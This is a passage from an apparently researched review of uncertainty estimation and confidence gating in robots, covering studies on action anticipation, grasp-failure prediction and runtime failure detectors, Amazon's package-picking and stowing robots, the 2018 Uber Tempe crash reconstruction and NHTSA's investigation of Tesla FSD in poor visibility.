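A robot working beside a person may need to act before that person finishes moving. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a vision-language model, first-person kitchen video that stopped just before an action began, and asked it for the ten most likely next actions. The model returns text but not its internal probabilities, so the researchers asked five times per clip and derived a confidence score from the answers.

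The study compared using a single list with three ways of combining all five. One method counts how many runs put the same action in the same position, another weights those votes by the model's stated confidence, and the third estimates an overall order from every pair of actions in the lists.

| Method | Top guess right, EGTEA Gaze+ | ECE | Top guess right, EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
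| Single run | 16.0% | 0.24 | 2.6% | 0.25 |
| Agreement between runs | 16.2% | 0.60 | 3.0% | 0.60 |
| Agreement weighted by stated confidence | 16.2% | 0.62 | 3.1% | 0.63 |
| Pairwise order | 15.1% | 0.70 | 2.6% | 0.64 |

Combining runs barely changed the accuracy and made the scores much too high. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, the agreement score averaged at least 0.57 for guesses that were right 3% of the time. So few answers were right that underconfidence can explain little of the error, as with DETR at night. The model often repeated the same wrong guess. Some wrong guesses were unavoidable, because a person standing at an open fridge could do several things next.

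Such low accuracy limits how often any gate can let the robot act. If the robot must be right in 90% of its actions, it can act on at most 18% of the EGTEA Gaze+ clips and 3.4% of the EPIC-KITCHENS-100 clips, even with a perfect ranking. Du and colleagues plot coverage and accuracy against the threshold. They report that as the threshold rises, the pairwise method stays more accurate than the other methods but loses coverage faster. They take this as a sign that the method suits a cautious gate despite its poor calibration.

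That conclusion may be premature because the four methods put their scores on different scales, so a threshold of 0.7 can mean acting on many clips with one method and few with another. A fair comparison would match coverage, as the seven-score comparison did. The agreement score comes from five runs, so it can take only five values, from 0.2 to 1, and thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 lead to the same decisions.

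In one example with a threshold of 0.39, the single run gave no action a high enough score, so the robot would not have responded. Agreement between runs left three candidates, including the right one, and the robot could have asked the person about them. The pairwise method left only "remove food", which was wrong.

The study applied these gates only in calculations on recordings. It used one lightweight model, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence about larger models. It does show that repeating a question and counting matching answers is not a safe substitute for a tested confidence score.

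### A planner that looks again

In both of those studies, the case ends when the system defers. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu (2025) simulated a robot arm that can look again and continue. A network assigns probabilities to relations in the picture, such as "the can is on the box", and a planner uses them to work out how to build a stack.

With a threshold of 0.7, the planner treats a relation as true if its probability is above 0.7 and as false if it is below 0.3. If an important relation's probability is in between, the robot moves the camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then examines the scene again. It makes at most three attempts.

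The researchers measured success at five thresholds in their main tests and in a further test with five household objects.

| Threshold | Success, main tests | Extra looks or pushes per task, main tests | Success, further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 88.0% | 0.8 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 90.7% | 1.1 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 85.0% | 1.8 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 78.0% | 3.0 | 78% |

In the main tests, a planner that never looked or pushed to gather information had a success rate of 86.0%. A planner with a badly chosen threshold did worse.

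At low thresholds, the planner relies on doubtful relations. Wu and Yu attribute the poorer results at high thresholds to the extra looks, which slow the task. Judging from their figures, the robot would also often use up its three attempts before it was certain enough to plan. Each look removed about 29% of the remaining uncertainty. Starting from an uncertainty of 0.5, the robot would need two looks to get below 0.3, the level required at a threshold of 0.7, but five to get below 0.1.

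They describe the thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8 as a plateau. Success varied by 5.7 points across that range, and chance could explain that difference if each threshold had 150 trials, as the main result did. In the further test, a threshold of 0.6 produced one more success in 50 trials than 0.7 did.

The paper also gives a narrower range, 0.66 to 0.78, for the best threshold. The researchers calculated this range rather than measuring it in trials. They assumed three possible curves for success and three for planning time, and for each pair looked for the threshold with the most success per unit of time. Their arithmetic is wrong. For the main pair, their formula puts the optimum near 1/*b*, which is about 0.21 with their fitted *b* of 4.73, but they report 0.73. Maximizing the ratio directly with their fitted curves gives about 0.37.

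The main success curve can't be right, because it keeps rising as the threshold rises. It predicts 88% success at a threshold of 0.9, but the robot achieved 78%.

The measured sweep is better evidence, but its average of 3.0 extra looks or pushes at a threshold of 0.9 exceeds the maximum of two that the published procedure allows in three attempts. The robot may have restarted the procedure within a task. The simulation also made the task easier, since every feasible grasp succeeded and the lighting never changed.

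### Why one threshold matters more than another

The threshold mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty score for the activity network, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 changed little for the stacking robot. Much of this difference comes from the size of the change. The activity network's gate went from accepting every case to accepting one in ten, and the stacking robot also lost 12.7 points when its threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

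The error count usually keeps rising as the gate opens, because a robot that acts more often takes more wrong actions. Task success instead peaks at a middle threshold, because both wrong actions and excessive caution reduce it. Near that peak, a small change in the threshold has little effect on success, because the change in failures from wrong actions largely offsets the change in failures from caution. If errors and deferrals were both penalized, the activity gate's total penalty would be similarly flat around its own best threshold.

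The fallback affects how wide that region is. The simulated arm can easily take another look, which usually helps, so a threshold that is slightly too strict does little harm. If the fallback is to call somebody from another room or to stop in a busy aisle, a threshold that is too strict by the same amount could do much more harm.

The number of cases a threshold affects also depends on the network's scores. Gaus and colleagues used an entropy threshold of 0.476 on EGO4D and 0.014 on iAssist to act on 80% of clean cases. The iAssist network gave its top answer a mean score of about 0.985, so raising a confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would probably affect few of its decisions. The same change could stop a robot in most cases if its network's scores cluster around 0.7. Designers therefore have to find a safe range on their own labelled cases rather than borrow one, such as 0.6 to 0.8,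 from another robot.

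## Gates tested on physical robots

Robots acted on mistaken matches even before they used deep networks. In an older grasping system for ROS, a widely used set of robot software, a detector compared objects on a table with models in a database. If it found a match, the robot used a grasp planned for that model. Otherwise, the robot planned a grasp from the cluster of points its sensors had recorded. The rest of the software treated accepted matches as correct, and the developers blamed many failed grasps on this. In one case, the detector mistook a wine glass for a can of tennis balls, so the robot planned its grasp for the wrong shape.

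A confidence gate could have stopped some of those grasps, but a higher success rate alone doesn't show that the gate helps. Suppose a robot without a gate attempts 100 picks and succeeds in 80. With a gate, it attempts 50 and succeeds in 45. The success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the robot completes 35 fewer picks. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious a failed pick is and what the fallback does with the other 50.

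### Calling a person

In a factory, a robot can fall back on a human operator. Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nag and colleagues (2016), in *Addressing Perception Uncertainty Induced Failure Modes in Robotic Bin-Picking*, built such a system for Baxter, a two-armed robot with a 3D camera that had to pick parts from mixed bins. The software estimated its confidence in each part match and called a remote operator if it flagged a perception failure, or if uncertainty about a part's position kept it from planning how to separate that part from the others.

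A third problem was that a part could shift in the gripper, so the robot put it down slightly out of place. Baxter corrected the position itself, using small movements that needed no further sensing. A person would have added little, because the robot already had the right part and only had to place it more accurately.

If a robot makes 300 picks an hour and requests human help on 5% of them, its 15 requests, at two minutes each, take up half an hour of an operator's time. A stricter threshold that doubles the requests would take up the full hour. The operator also can't correct false confidence, because the robot doesn't request help when it has high confidence in a wrong match.

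### Predicting whether a grasp will hold

Networks that propose grasps usually give each one a quality score, and the robot tries the highest-scoring grasps first. In *Introspective Overconfidence Prediction of 6-DOF Robotic Grasp Estimators via Multimodal Feature Fusion* (2023), Kaynar, Rexhepi and Steinbach trained a second network, a supervisor, to reject grasps that the first network had scored too highly.

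They ran an existing grasp estimator on real depth images of objects whose exact shapes and positions were known. They then calculated how much friction the fingers would need to hold the object in each proposed grasp. A grasp that scored above 0.4 counted as overconfident if it needed a friction coefficient above 0.4. The supervisor learned to predict this label from the depth image and the points around the grasp. The table shows its results on images from two cameras.

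| | Kinect | RealSense |
|---|---|---|
| Grasps scoring above 0.4 | 31,843 | 23,244 |
| Good grasps among them | 21% | 22% |
| Share the supervisor kept | 23% | 26% |
| Good grasps among those kept | 57% | 54% |
| Good grasps it rejected | 39% | 37% |

The supervisor more than doubled the share of good grasps, but it kept only about a quarter of the proposals, and over 40% of those were still bad. Losing good grasps matters less here than with most gates, because a robot needs only one good grasp per object. If the supervisor rejects all of them, the robot needs a fallback.

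The 21% covers every proposal above 0.4, but a robot tries only the best ones, so it wouldn't necessarily fail four times in five. Kaynar and colleagues put the failure rate of leading estimators at 10–15%. They left robot trials to future work, so the study doesn't show how much the supervisor would lower that rate.

Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception*, predict grasp failure from disagreement between three networks that estimate an object's position and orientation. One, the principal estimator, guides the grasp, and the other two serve as checks. Each check's estimate can differ from the principal's in three directions and three angles, which gives 12 numbers in all. A small network uses these numbers to score whether the grasp will succeed. Unlike the members of a typical ensemble, the three estimators have different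 designs, so they may be less likely to make the same mistake.

The training images were real photographs of 15 objects in cluttered scenes, but all the grasps were simulated, because setting up thousands of exact object positions on a real table would have introduced too much error. The researchers manually designed one grasp for each combination of object and gripper, then shifted it by the principal estimator's error. A trial succeeded if the object moved no more than 5 cm relative to the gripper during a 15-second lift. The table gives the share of outcomes that each method predicted correctly.

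| Method | Parallel gripper | Flexible hand |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the object's more common outcome | 75% | 80% |
| Threshold on average disagreement | 80% | 86% |
| Network trained on all objects | 89% | 91% |

The first row is a calculation from the success rates that Joyce and colleagues report for each object. It shows how much of the accuracy comes just from knowing which objects are easy to grasp and which are hard. The network adds 11 to 14 percentage points, so the disagreement between estimators carries information about individual grasps.

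The network's accuracy on new images may be lower. The researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the test images, and they shuffled the images before dividing them, so views of the same scene could appear in both the training and test sets. They also dropped any case in which one of the estimators didn't detect the object. The simulator contained no neighbouring objects for the gripper to hit, and the researchers had to estimate weights and friction. Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, bad grasps that the network would allow and good ones that it would refuse, so the 89% figure gives neither coverage nor selective risk.

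### Estimating success during a task

A vision-language-action model may take many steps to fold a towel, and any of them can go wrong. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that such a task will succeed and updates that estimate as the robot works. It uses the model's internal features because many newer models produce continuous movements without probabilities.

The method first measures how familiar the current situation is from successful demonstrations. During training, every moment of every demonstration gets a random list of +1s and −1s, each equally likely, and a network tries to predict the list from the features. The network can learn the list exactly if a situation occurs only once, but if it occurs *n* times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which the +1s and −1s partly cancel. The mean square of the predicted numbers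 is then 1/*n* on average, so four occurrences give 0.25 and 100 give 0.01. A large mean square therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation.

The network also uses the step number, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a failure after one. The software combines the network's outputs so far and converts them into a probability with Platt scaling, fitted on a separate set of successful and failed runs.

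Huang and colleagues tested this in 151 physical runs with a Franka arm. They used the estimates to forecast outcomes, but no threshold or fallback changed what the arm did, so the test didn't compare a gated system with an ungated one. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better.

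| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.16 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The mean ECE over the three tasks was 0.10. The last column shows the calculated score for a constant forecast, which predicts each task's overall success rate in every run. For a success rate *p*, that score is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 for the towel. The constant forecast scored better than the method on all three tasks, even though it can't tell a good run from a bad one. It had the advantage of using success rates known only after the test, but these scores still provide no evidence that the method could identify runs that were about to fail.

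The ECE figures are also rough. If ten runs each have a true success probability of 0.5, the observed success rate will differ from 0.5 by about 0.12 on average, just by chance. There were only 48 towel runs to divide into groups, so much of an ECE of 0.16 could be due to chance.

The simulated tests are more encouraging. Huang and colleagues compared their method with a constant forecast that always gave the success rate from earlier runs. The constant forecast had the lower ECE, 0.017 compared with 0.062, but it would be useless for a gate because it can't separate failures from successes (AUROC 0.5). Their method reached an AUROC of 0.88.

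### From a forecast to a prevented failure

A forecast that ranks runs well can prevent failures only if it comes early enough and the fallback works. If the estimate drops only after the robot has knocked over a cup, stopping the arm is too late to prevent the accident.

Huang and colleagues tested a fallback in simulation, where a stronger control model took over briefly when the estimate was low. Without help, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of 300 runs. When low estimates triggered help in 10% of runs, it succeeded in 94.7%, a gain of 18 successes from 30 interventions. Help in a random 9% of runs raised success only to 89.7%, so it mattered which runs got help.

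That is good evidence that the estimates contain useful information, but a working robot could not have used them in this way. The researchers ranked the runs by their highest risk over the whole recording, so the choice of which runs to help depended on events that hadn't yet happened. More help didn't reliably improve the result. Success was 92.0% with help in 30% of runs, lower than with help in 10%. Calling the stronger model at a fixed time in 27.3% of runs gave a success rate of 94.0%.

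### Unfamiliar scenes and failed tasks

Failure detectors monitor a robot while it works and raise an alarm if the task seems to be going wrong. Many learn what successful runs look like and flag anything unusual. *EqC* (2026), a study of robots that keep learning, warns against equating unusual situations with failure. A robot may cope well with a new tablecloth, in which case calling a person would only interrupt it, and it may still drop a cup in a familiar scene. The study therefore labels runs by whether the task succeeded.

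Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, set an alarm threshold using only successful runs. At each moment, a network scores how unusual the robot's observations or planned movements are. The threshold at that moment is the average score of successful runs plus a margin, so it can be higher during a difficult grasp than while the arm crosses an empty table. Conformal prediction, a method related to conformal risk control, sets the margin to limit how often a successful run triggers an alarm. This method does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch, and the limit on false alarms holds only if later successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

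Xu and colleagues ran some of their physical tests under conditions the robot had not seen in training. In one, it had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, when training had included neither crumpled towels nor the spatula. In another, it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. They report that their method detected failures more accurately and sooner than earlier detectors across simulation and hardware.

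### Alarms on a physical arm

One of their detectors did less well in a later comparison by another group. In *RAFAIL*, Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) recorded 178 runs of a UR10e arm on three tasks, varying the positions of the objects and placing unrelated objects in the background. The control model had learned each task from only 12 demonstrations and failed in 135 of the runs.

The paper's own detector checks only pairs of objects that matter to the task, such as the gripper and the cup, or the cup and the bowl. A large vision-language model identifies beforehand which pairs matter at each stage. During the task, the software raises an alarm if a pair looks unusual and its estimated importance at that stage is above 0.5. A new object in the background belongs to no such pair, so it shouldn't trigger an alarm.

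| Task | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Place a cylinder in a bowl | 15 of 45 | 0 of 13 |
| Pour a ball from a cup into a bowl | 39 of 48 | 2 of 12 |
| Set a fallen cup upright | 25 of 42 | 3 of 18 |
| All tasks | 79 of 135 (59%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |

The detector missed two thirds of the failures in the first task. Schneider and colleagues say that runs with small position errors can look much like successful ones and escape detection. The best competing method overall, which measures how much the robot's planned movements vary when the model generates them several times, caught 47% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. The detector from Xu and colleagues caught 70% of failures but also flagged 58% of successes. With a different way of summarizing the camera data, it caught 26% and flagged 23%. The control model used in the comparison doesn't provide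 the compact summary this detector normally uses, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Focusing on important pairs made a large difference. When the researchers treated every pair as important all the time, the detector caught 86% of failures but raised false alarms in 70% of successful runs. When they encoded the whole scene at once, it caught 41% of failures and raised false alarms in 53% of successful runs.

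Combining detectors also involves a trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. One method in the comparison raised an alarm only if the movements varied widely and the scene looked unusual. It flagged at most 5% of successful runs but caught at most 10% of failures. Raising an alarm when either detector fires would catch more failures, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that this can also increase false alarms. If two detectors each flag 10% of successful runs, together they could flag up to 20%.

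Timing is harder to judge. Schneider and colleagues marked by hand when each failure occurred and plotted the first alarm relative to that moment. Their detector's alarms tended to come close to the failure, while those of several other detectors came well before or after it. An alarm close to the failure is good evidence that the detector is responding to the right event, but it may leave no time to prevent it. For example, an alarm as the ball misses the bowl can stop the robot from continuing with an empty cup, but it comes too late to prevent the miss.

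The researchers evaluated all the detectors on the same runs, so apparently no detector stopped the arm. The counts still show what could have happened if every alarm had come in time to stop it.

| | Without a detector | Stopping at every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the robot finished | 178 | 94 |
| Successful runs | 43 | 38 |
| Success per finished run | 24% | 40% |

The detector would have stopped 84 runs, leaving coverage at 53%. The success rate among the runs that the robot finished would have risen by 16 percentage points, but 60% of those runs would still have failed. The robot would also have completed five fewer tasks, so the fallback would have to complete at least five of the stopped runs to make up the loss. A person who could complete half of the stopped runs would bring the total to 80 completed tasks.

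### Clutter and lighting in the same test

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both failures and successes. It reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model and outputs a single failure-risk score. In *SAFECAST* (2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues retrained this detector using runs with added distractors, changed backgrounds or reworded instructions. They then tested both versions on a physical Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, changed lighting and different starting positions.

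The F1 score measures performance by combining the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows F1 scores averaged over a range of thresholds for two control models, π0 and π0-FAST.

| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Original | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Retrained on altered scenes | 0.54 | 0.81 |

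Retraining helped with both models, but with π0 the improved detector still had a much lower F1 score than a rule that stops every run. That rule is useless in practice, but it scores well because it catches every failure and, judging from its score, about 58% of the runs with π0 failed. F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left alone, so the comparison puts a detector that raises few alarms at a disadvantage.

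At a threshold meant to flag about 10% of successful runs, the retrained detector had an F1 score of 0.30 with π0. If its alarms were right at least as often as random ones, it caught only about a fifth of the failures. With π0-FAST, its F1 score at the same threshold was 0.69, which under the same assumption means it caught roughly between half and three quarters of them. A designer therefore can't assume that a detector tested with one control model will work as well with another.

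These physical results combine all the changes, so they don't show how the detector coped with lighting or clutter alone. Rasouli and colleagues varied clutter separately, but their arm had no failure detector. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues added lighting changes, new table textures and other variations to the training runs. The detector generally worked worse when trained on all of these variations than when trained with only a distractor object and reworded instructions.

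### Comparing a robot with and without its gate

Hu and colleagues made the most direct physical comparison so far. Their moving-camera robot succeeded in 94% of trials with its confidence handling and 86% without it. Dixit and colleagues tested a different use of calibration by comparing two safety margins on a walking robot. Neither group counted how often a wrong detection passed a confidence gate.

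Researchers could count that by setting tables with two similar mugs, as in the tests suggested earlier, and running the robot on each arrangement once with the gate and once without. They would also have to record what the fallback did.

Such a trial would have to be large because the most important errors may be rare. Suppose the gate reduces wrong grasps from 5% to 2% of all runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, researchers would need nearly 600 runs with the gate and as many without it.

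## Evidence from robots and vehicles in use

Amazon's package-sorting robots make about 1,200 picks in 20 seconds, as many as the physical comparison just described would need. Robots in daily use therefore produce enough outcomes to measure small changes in failure rates. Vehicles on public roads also encounter situations that nobody thought to test. After a serious crash, investigators sometimes publish a moment-by-moment account of what the software did. But companies rarely publish the confidence scores, so people often have to infer that a particular robot or car was overconfident.

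### Choosing among packages

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes Robin, an Amazon robot that lifts packages off a cluttered conveyor belt with up to eight suction cups and places them on small mobile robots. The software outlines every package in the camera image, generates several possible picks for each, and uses a learned model to estimate each pick's chance of success. It then checks the picks from the highest estimate down, and the robot carries out the first one it can reach without a collision.

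The robot uses the score to rank possible picks. Li and colleagues describe no minimum score, so the robot would presumably try a pick with an estimated 40% chance of success if every better one were blocked. If it can't reach any package safely, the conveyor brings the next pile.

The score also differs from a detector's confidence. The model uses measurements such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface, the number of suction cups in use and how well they line up with the surface. A network that was given only the colour image around the pick did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.57 on picks near the centre of a package, compared with 0.76 for the model based on measurements. Li and colleagues also mention ranking packages by the confidence of the network that outlines them, but regard this as only an indirect sign of whether a package is partly hidden or crumpled.

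They compared several ranking methods across the fleet, with over a million picks for each.

| How the software ranked packages | Picks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| By overlap, then height | 1,158,353 | 92.28% |
| By overlap, then learned score | 1,156,697 | 92.78% |
| By learned score alone | 1,160,005 | 93.73% |

Using the learned score alone cut failures from 7.7% to 6.3% of picks, a drop of almost a fifth. With this many picks, chance can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that a learned score can improve a working robot's choices, even when its AUROC is well below 1.

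In regular production, the system handled over 200 million packages with a reported success rate of 98%. At that rate, five million picks a day would include 100,000 failures. Li and colleagues found that many failures in their evaluation data had causes the model had no information about, such as worn suction cups. A flat, unobstructed package can get a high score and still fall because a cup leaks.

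These results don't show how often a robot picks the wrong object, because Robin doesn't have to pick a particular package. It lifts whichever one seems easiest and scans it afterwards.

Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, reported that the fleet handled up to six million packages a day and had handled over two billion in total. That total appears to include packages handled under the older ranking rules, not only those picked using the learned score. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) tested software that also adjusts the position of each pick and the choice of suction cups. It reports 20% fewer failures than a rule-based method, based on over two million picks in test stations.

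### Learning from the picks a robot makes

A robot learns the outcome only of the picks it attempts. If its software always avoids the edges of packages, its records can't show whether picks near the edge would have worked. A model trained on those records may then score such picks badly, or give them high scores that nobody has tested.

The Robin team dealt with this by replacing about 41,000 of 395,000 training examples with picks at more random positions. AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.85 on a test set of random picks and stayed at about 0.76 on central picks. Some of the random picks fail, but their outcomes make the score more useful where the robot has little experience.

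Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, studied a harder task, picking loose products such as bottles, books and soft toys. They had about 275,000 training picks, with roughly 11 successes for every failure. Networks trained on general photographs predicted success less well than a simpler model whose inputs experts had designed. A network did better than the simpler model only after the researchers trained it first on the warehouse's own colour, depth and object-category images and then on the outcomes of picks. A general vision model may therefore not provide a good grasp score without data from the robot's own workplace.

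### Handing an item back

Amazon's stowing robot has more ways to avoid a doubtful action. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot has placed over 500,000 items on crowded fabric shelves in a large warehouse. Its software predicts how much space the robot could make in each bin and how likely each manoeuvre is to succeed. It then matches the bins with up to 32 waiting items, considering both risk and expected time.

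If one match looks risky, the robot can often choose another item instead. If no item fits anywhere on a shelf unit, the unit leaves and the robot loses at least 12 seconds. At the target rate of 300 items an hour, that is the time it takes to stow one item, so deferring is cheap. By the cost rule described earlier, if a dropped item cost ten times as much as this delay, the robot should attempt a stow only when the chance of success is at least 90%. (The factor of ten is invented.)

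The robot also tests its prediction by touch before it places the new item. It pushes the items in the bin aside with a thin metal plank and measures the force. If this doesn't create the predicted space, the system can return the new item to storage. An overconfident prediction about space then wastes some time but doesn't necessarily damage anything. But a robot can't detect by touch that it has reached for the wrong mug, because the wrong mug feels much like the right one.

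Amazon designed the robot to stow 80% of the warehouse's items, and people handle the rest regardless of confidence score. A worker checks each item before it enters the system and keeps out liquids and damaged goods. Hudson and colleagues say that the robot matches human speed and packing density, but that result applies to items a person has already screened.

Zavattaro's August 2026 article in Automation World, a trade publication, gives similar advice for factories. She recommends that a stopped machine highlight the problem and show the operator a plain instruction such as "re-scan bin", rather than raw bounding boxes or error codes. She also advises checking the camera's calibration regularly, for example by having the robot present its tool to the camera at every shift change. These checks address calibration errors, which a confidence threshold can't catch, but she gives no data on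 how many they prevent.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how its automated driving system had interpreted her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the system did |
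|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | continued |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | continued |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | continued |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternated between vehicle and other | alternated between stationary and along the next lane | continued |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | continued |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | continued |
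| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as one. Whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore often treated her as stationary, although she was walking towards the car's lane. When it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle long enough to build a history, it predicted that she would travel along the road. The software also had no way to predict a path for an object in the "other" class.

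Better predictions could have given the car time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 m to stop. The NTSB's figures imply that the car was about 46 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. When the software recognized the danger, 1.2 seconds before the crash, the car was a little over 20 m away.

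The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver could take over. If the danger remained, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if this could prevent the collision. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

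The rules the NTSB describes depended on the object's class, its tracking history, its predicted path, the braking limits and a timer. The reconstruction gives no confidence scores and doesn't show the system applying a confidence threshold. The repeated changes of class suggest that the classification was uncertain, perhaps because two classes had similar scores, but this is an inference. The classifications also came from radar and lidar (laser scanning), so the crash isn't direct evidence of false confidence in a camera-based detector.

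The crash shows that detecting an object early isn't enough. Lowering the detection threshold would not have solved the main problem, since the system already had an object to track. A rule that treated changes of class as a warning might have helped, because by 4.2 seconds before impact the system had changed the object's class twice and the car was still about 80 m away.

### The safety driver as a fallback

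Uber relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car. Even an attentive driver would have had to notice the pedestrian without the system's help.

According to phone records, the driver was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. During that trip, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but its data show no interaction during the last 19 minutes.

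The NTSB also criticized Uber's oversight. The company could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did. It had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019). A second person could have watched the road or noticed that the driver wasn't watching it.

Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it gives an optimistic estimate.

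After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes, and to brake even if it can only reduce the severity of a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but the NTSB's timeline makes it plausible that keeping the tracking history would have helped.

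### Recognizing a blinded camera

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires driver supervision. FSD relies on cameras and includes a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

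NHTSA published its findings from the first stage in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

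A vehicle that the system fails to detect gets no confidence score, so it cannot trigger the fallback for low scores. Any warning then depends on the separate check for poor visibility.

NHTSA's summary gives no confidence scores for the vehicles or the visibility check, so it doesn't show whether either had a poorly chosen threshold. The agency says the data "raise concerns", which is a weaker claim than finding a safety defect.

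Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, one day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash to NHTSA. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which vehicles had it.

The agency then moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In July 2026, it asked Tesla for much of the information that a proper assessment of a confidence gate would need. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for:

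- the confidence value at which each driver alert starts
- the cut-off points for two versions of the software that checks visibility
- counts of correct warnings, false alarms, missed problems and correctly ignored images
- the time from the first sign of poor visibility to its detection, the alert and any handover to the driver
- changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking, and any increase in missed detections that resulted

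These questions suggest that NHTSA expects confidence thresholds to play a part in Tesla's system, but they don't establish how the system works. In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras, but it doesn't quote the document.

Even a correct warning helps only if the driver notices it. According to the letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the sound. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the changes affected drivers' ability to respond.

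Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In September, CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reported that the investigation covered 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

The same article reports that a Tesla hit a parked police car at a closed section of freeway in California on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Flares and emergency lights marked the scene, and experiments have shown that flashing lights can make detection scores fluctuate. But investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that the lights had affected the car's cameras.

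### What safety standards cover

Manufacturers of industrial robots must also consider functional safety standards, which concern whether a protective system works when people need it. The documents most relevant to protective cameras differ in scope.

| Document | Scope |
|---|---|
| IEC 61496 series | devices that sense people near machinery, including some camera-based devices |
| IEC TS 62998 | safety-related sensors that protect people |
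| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | the use of AI in functional safety |

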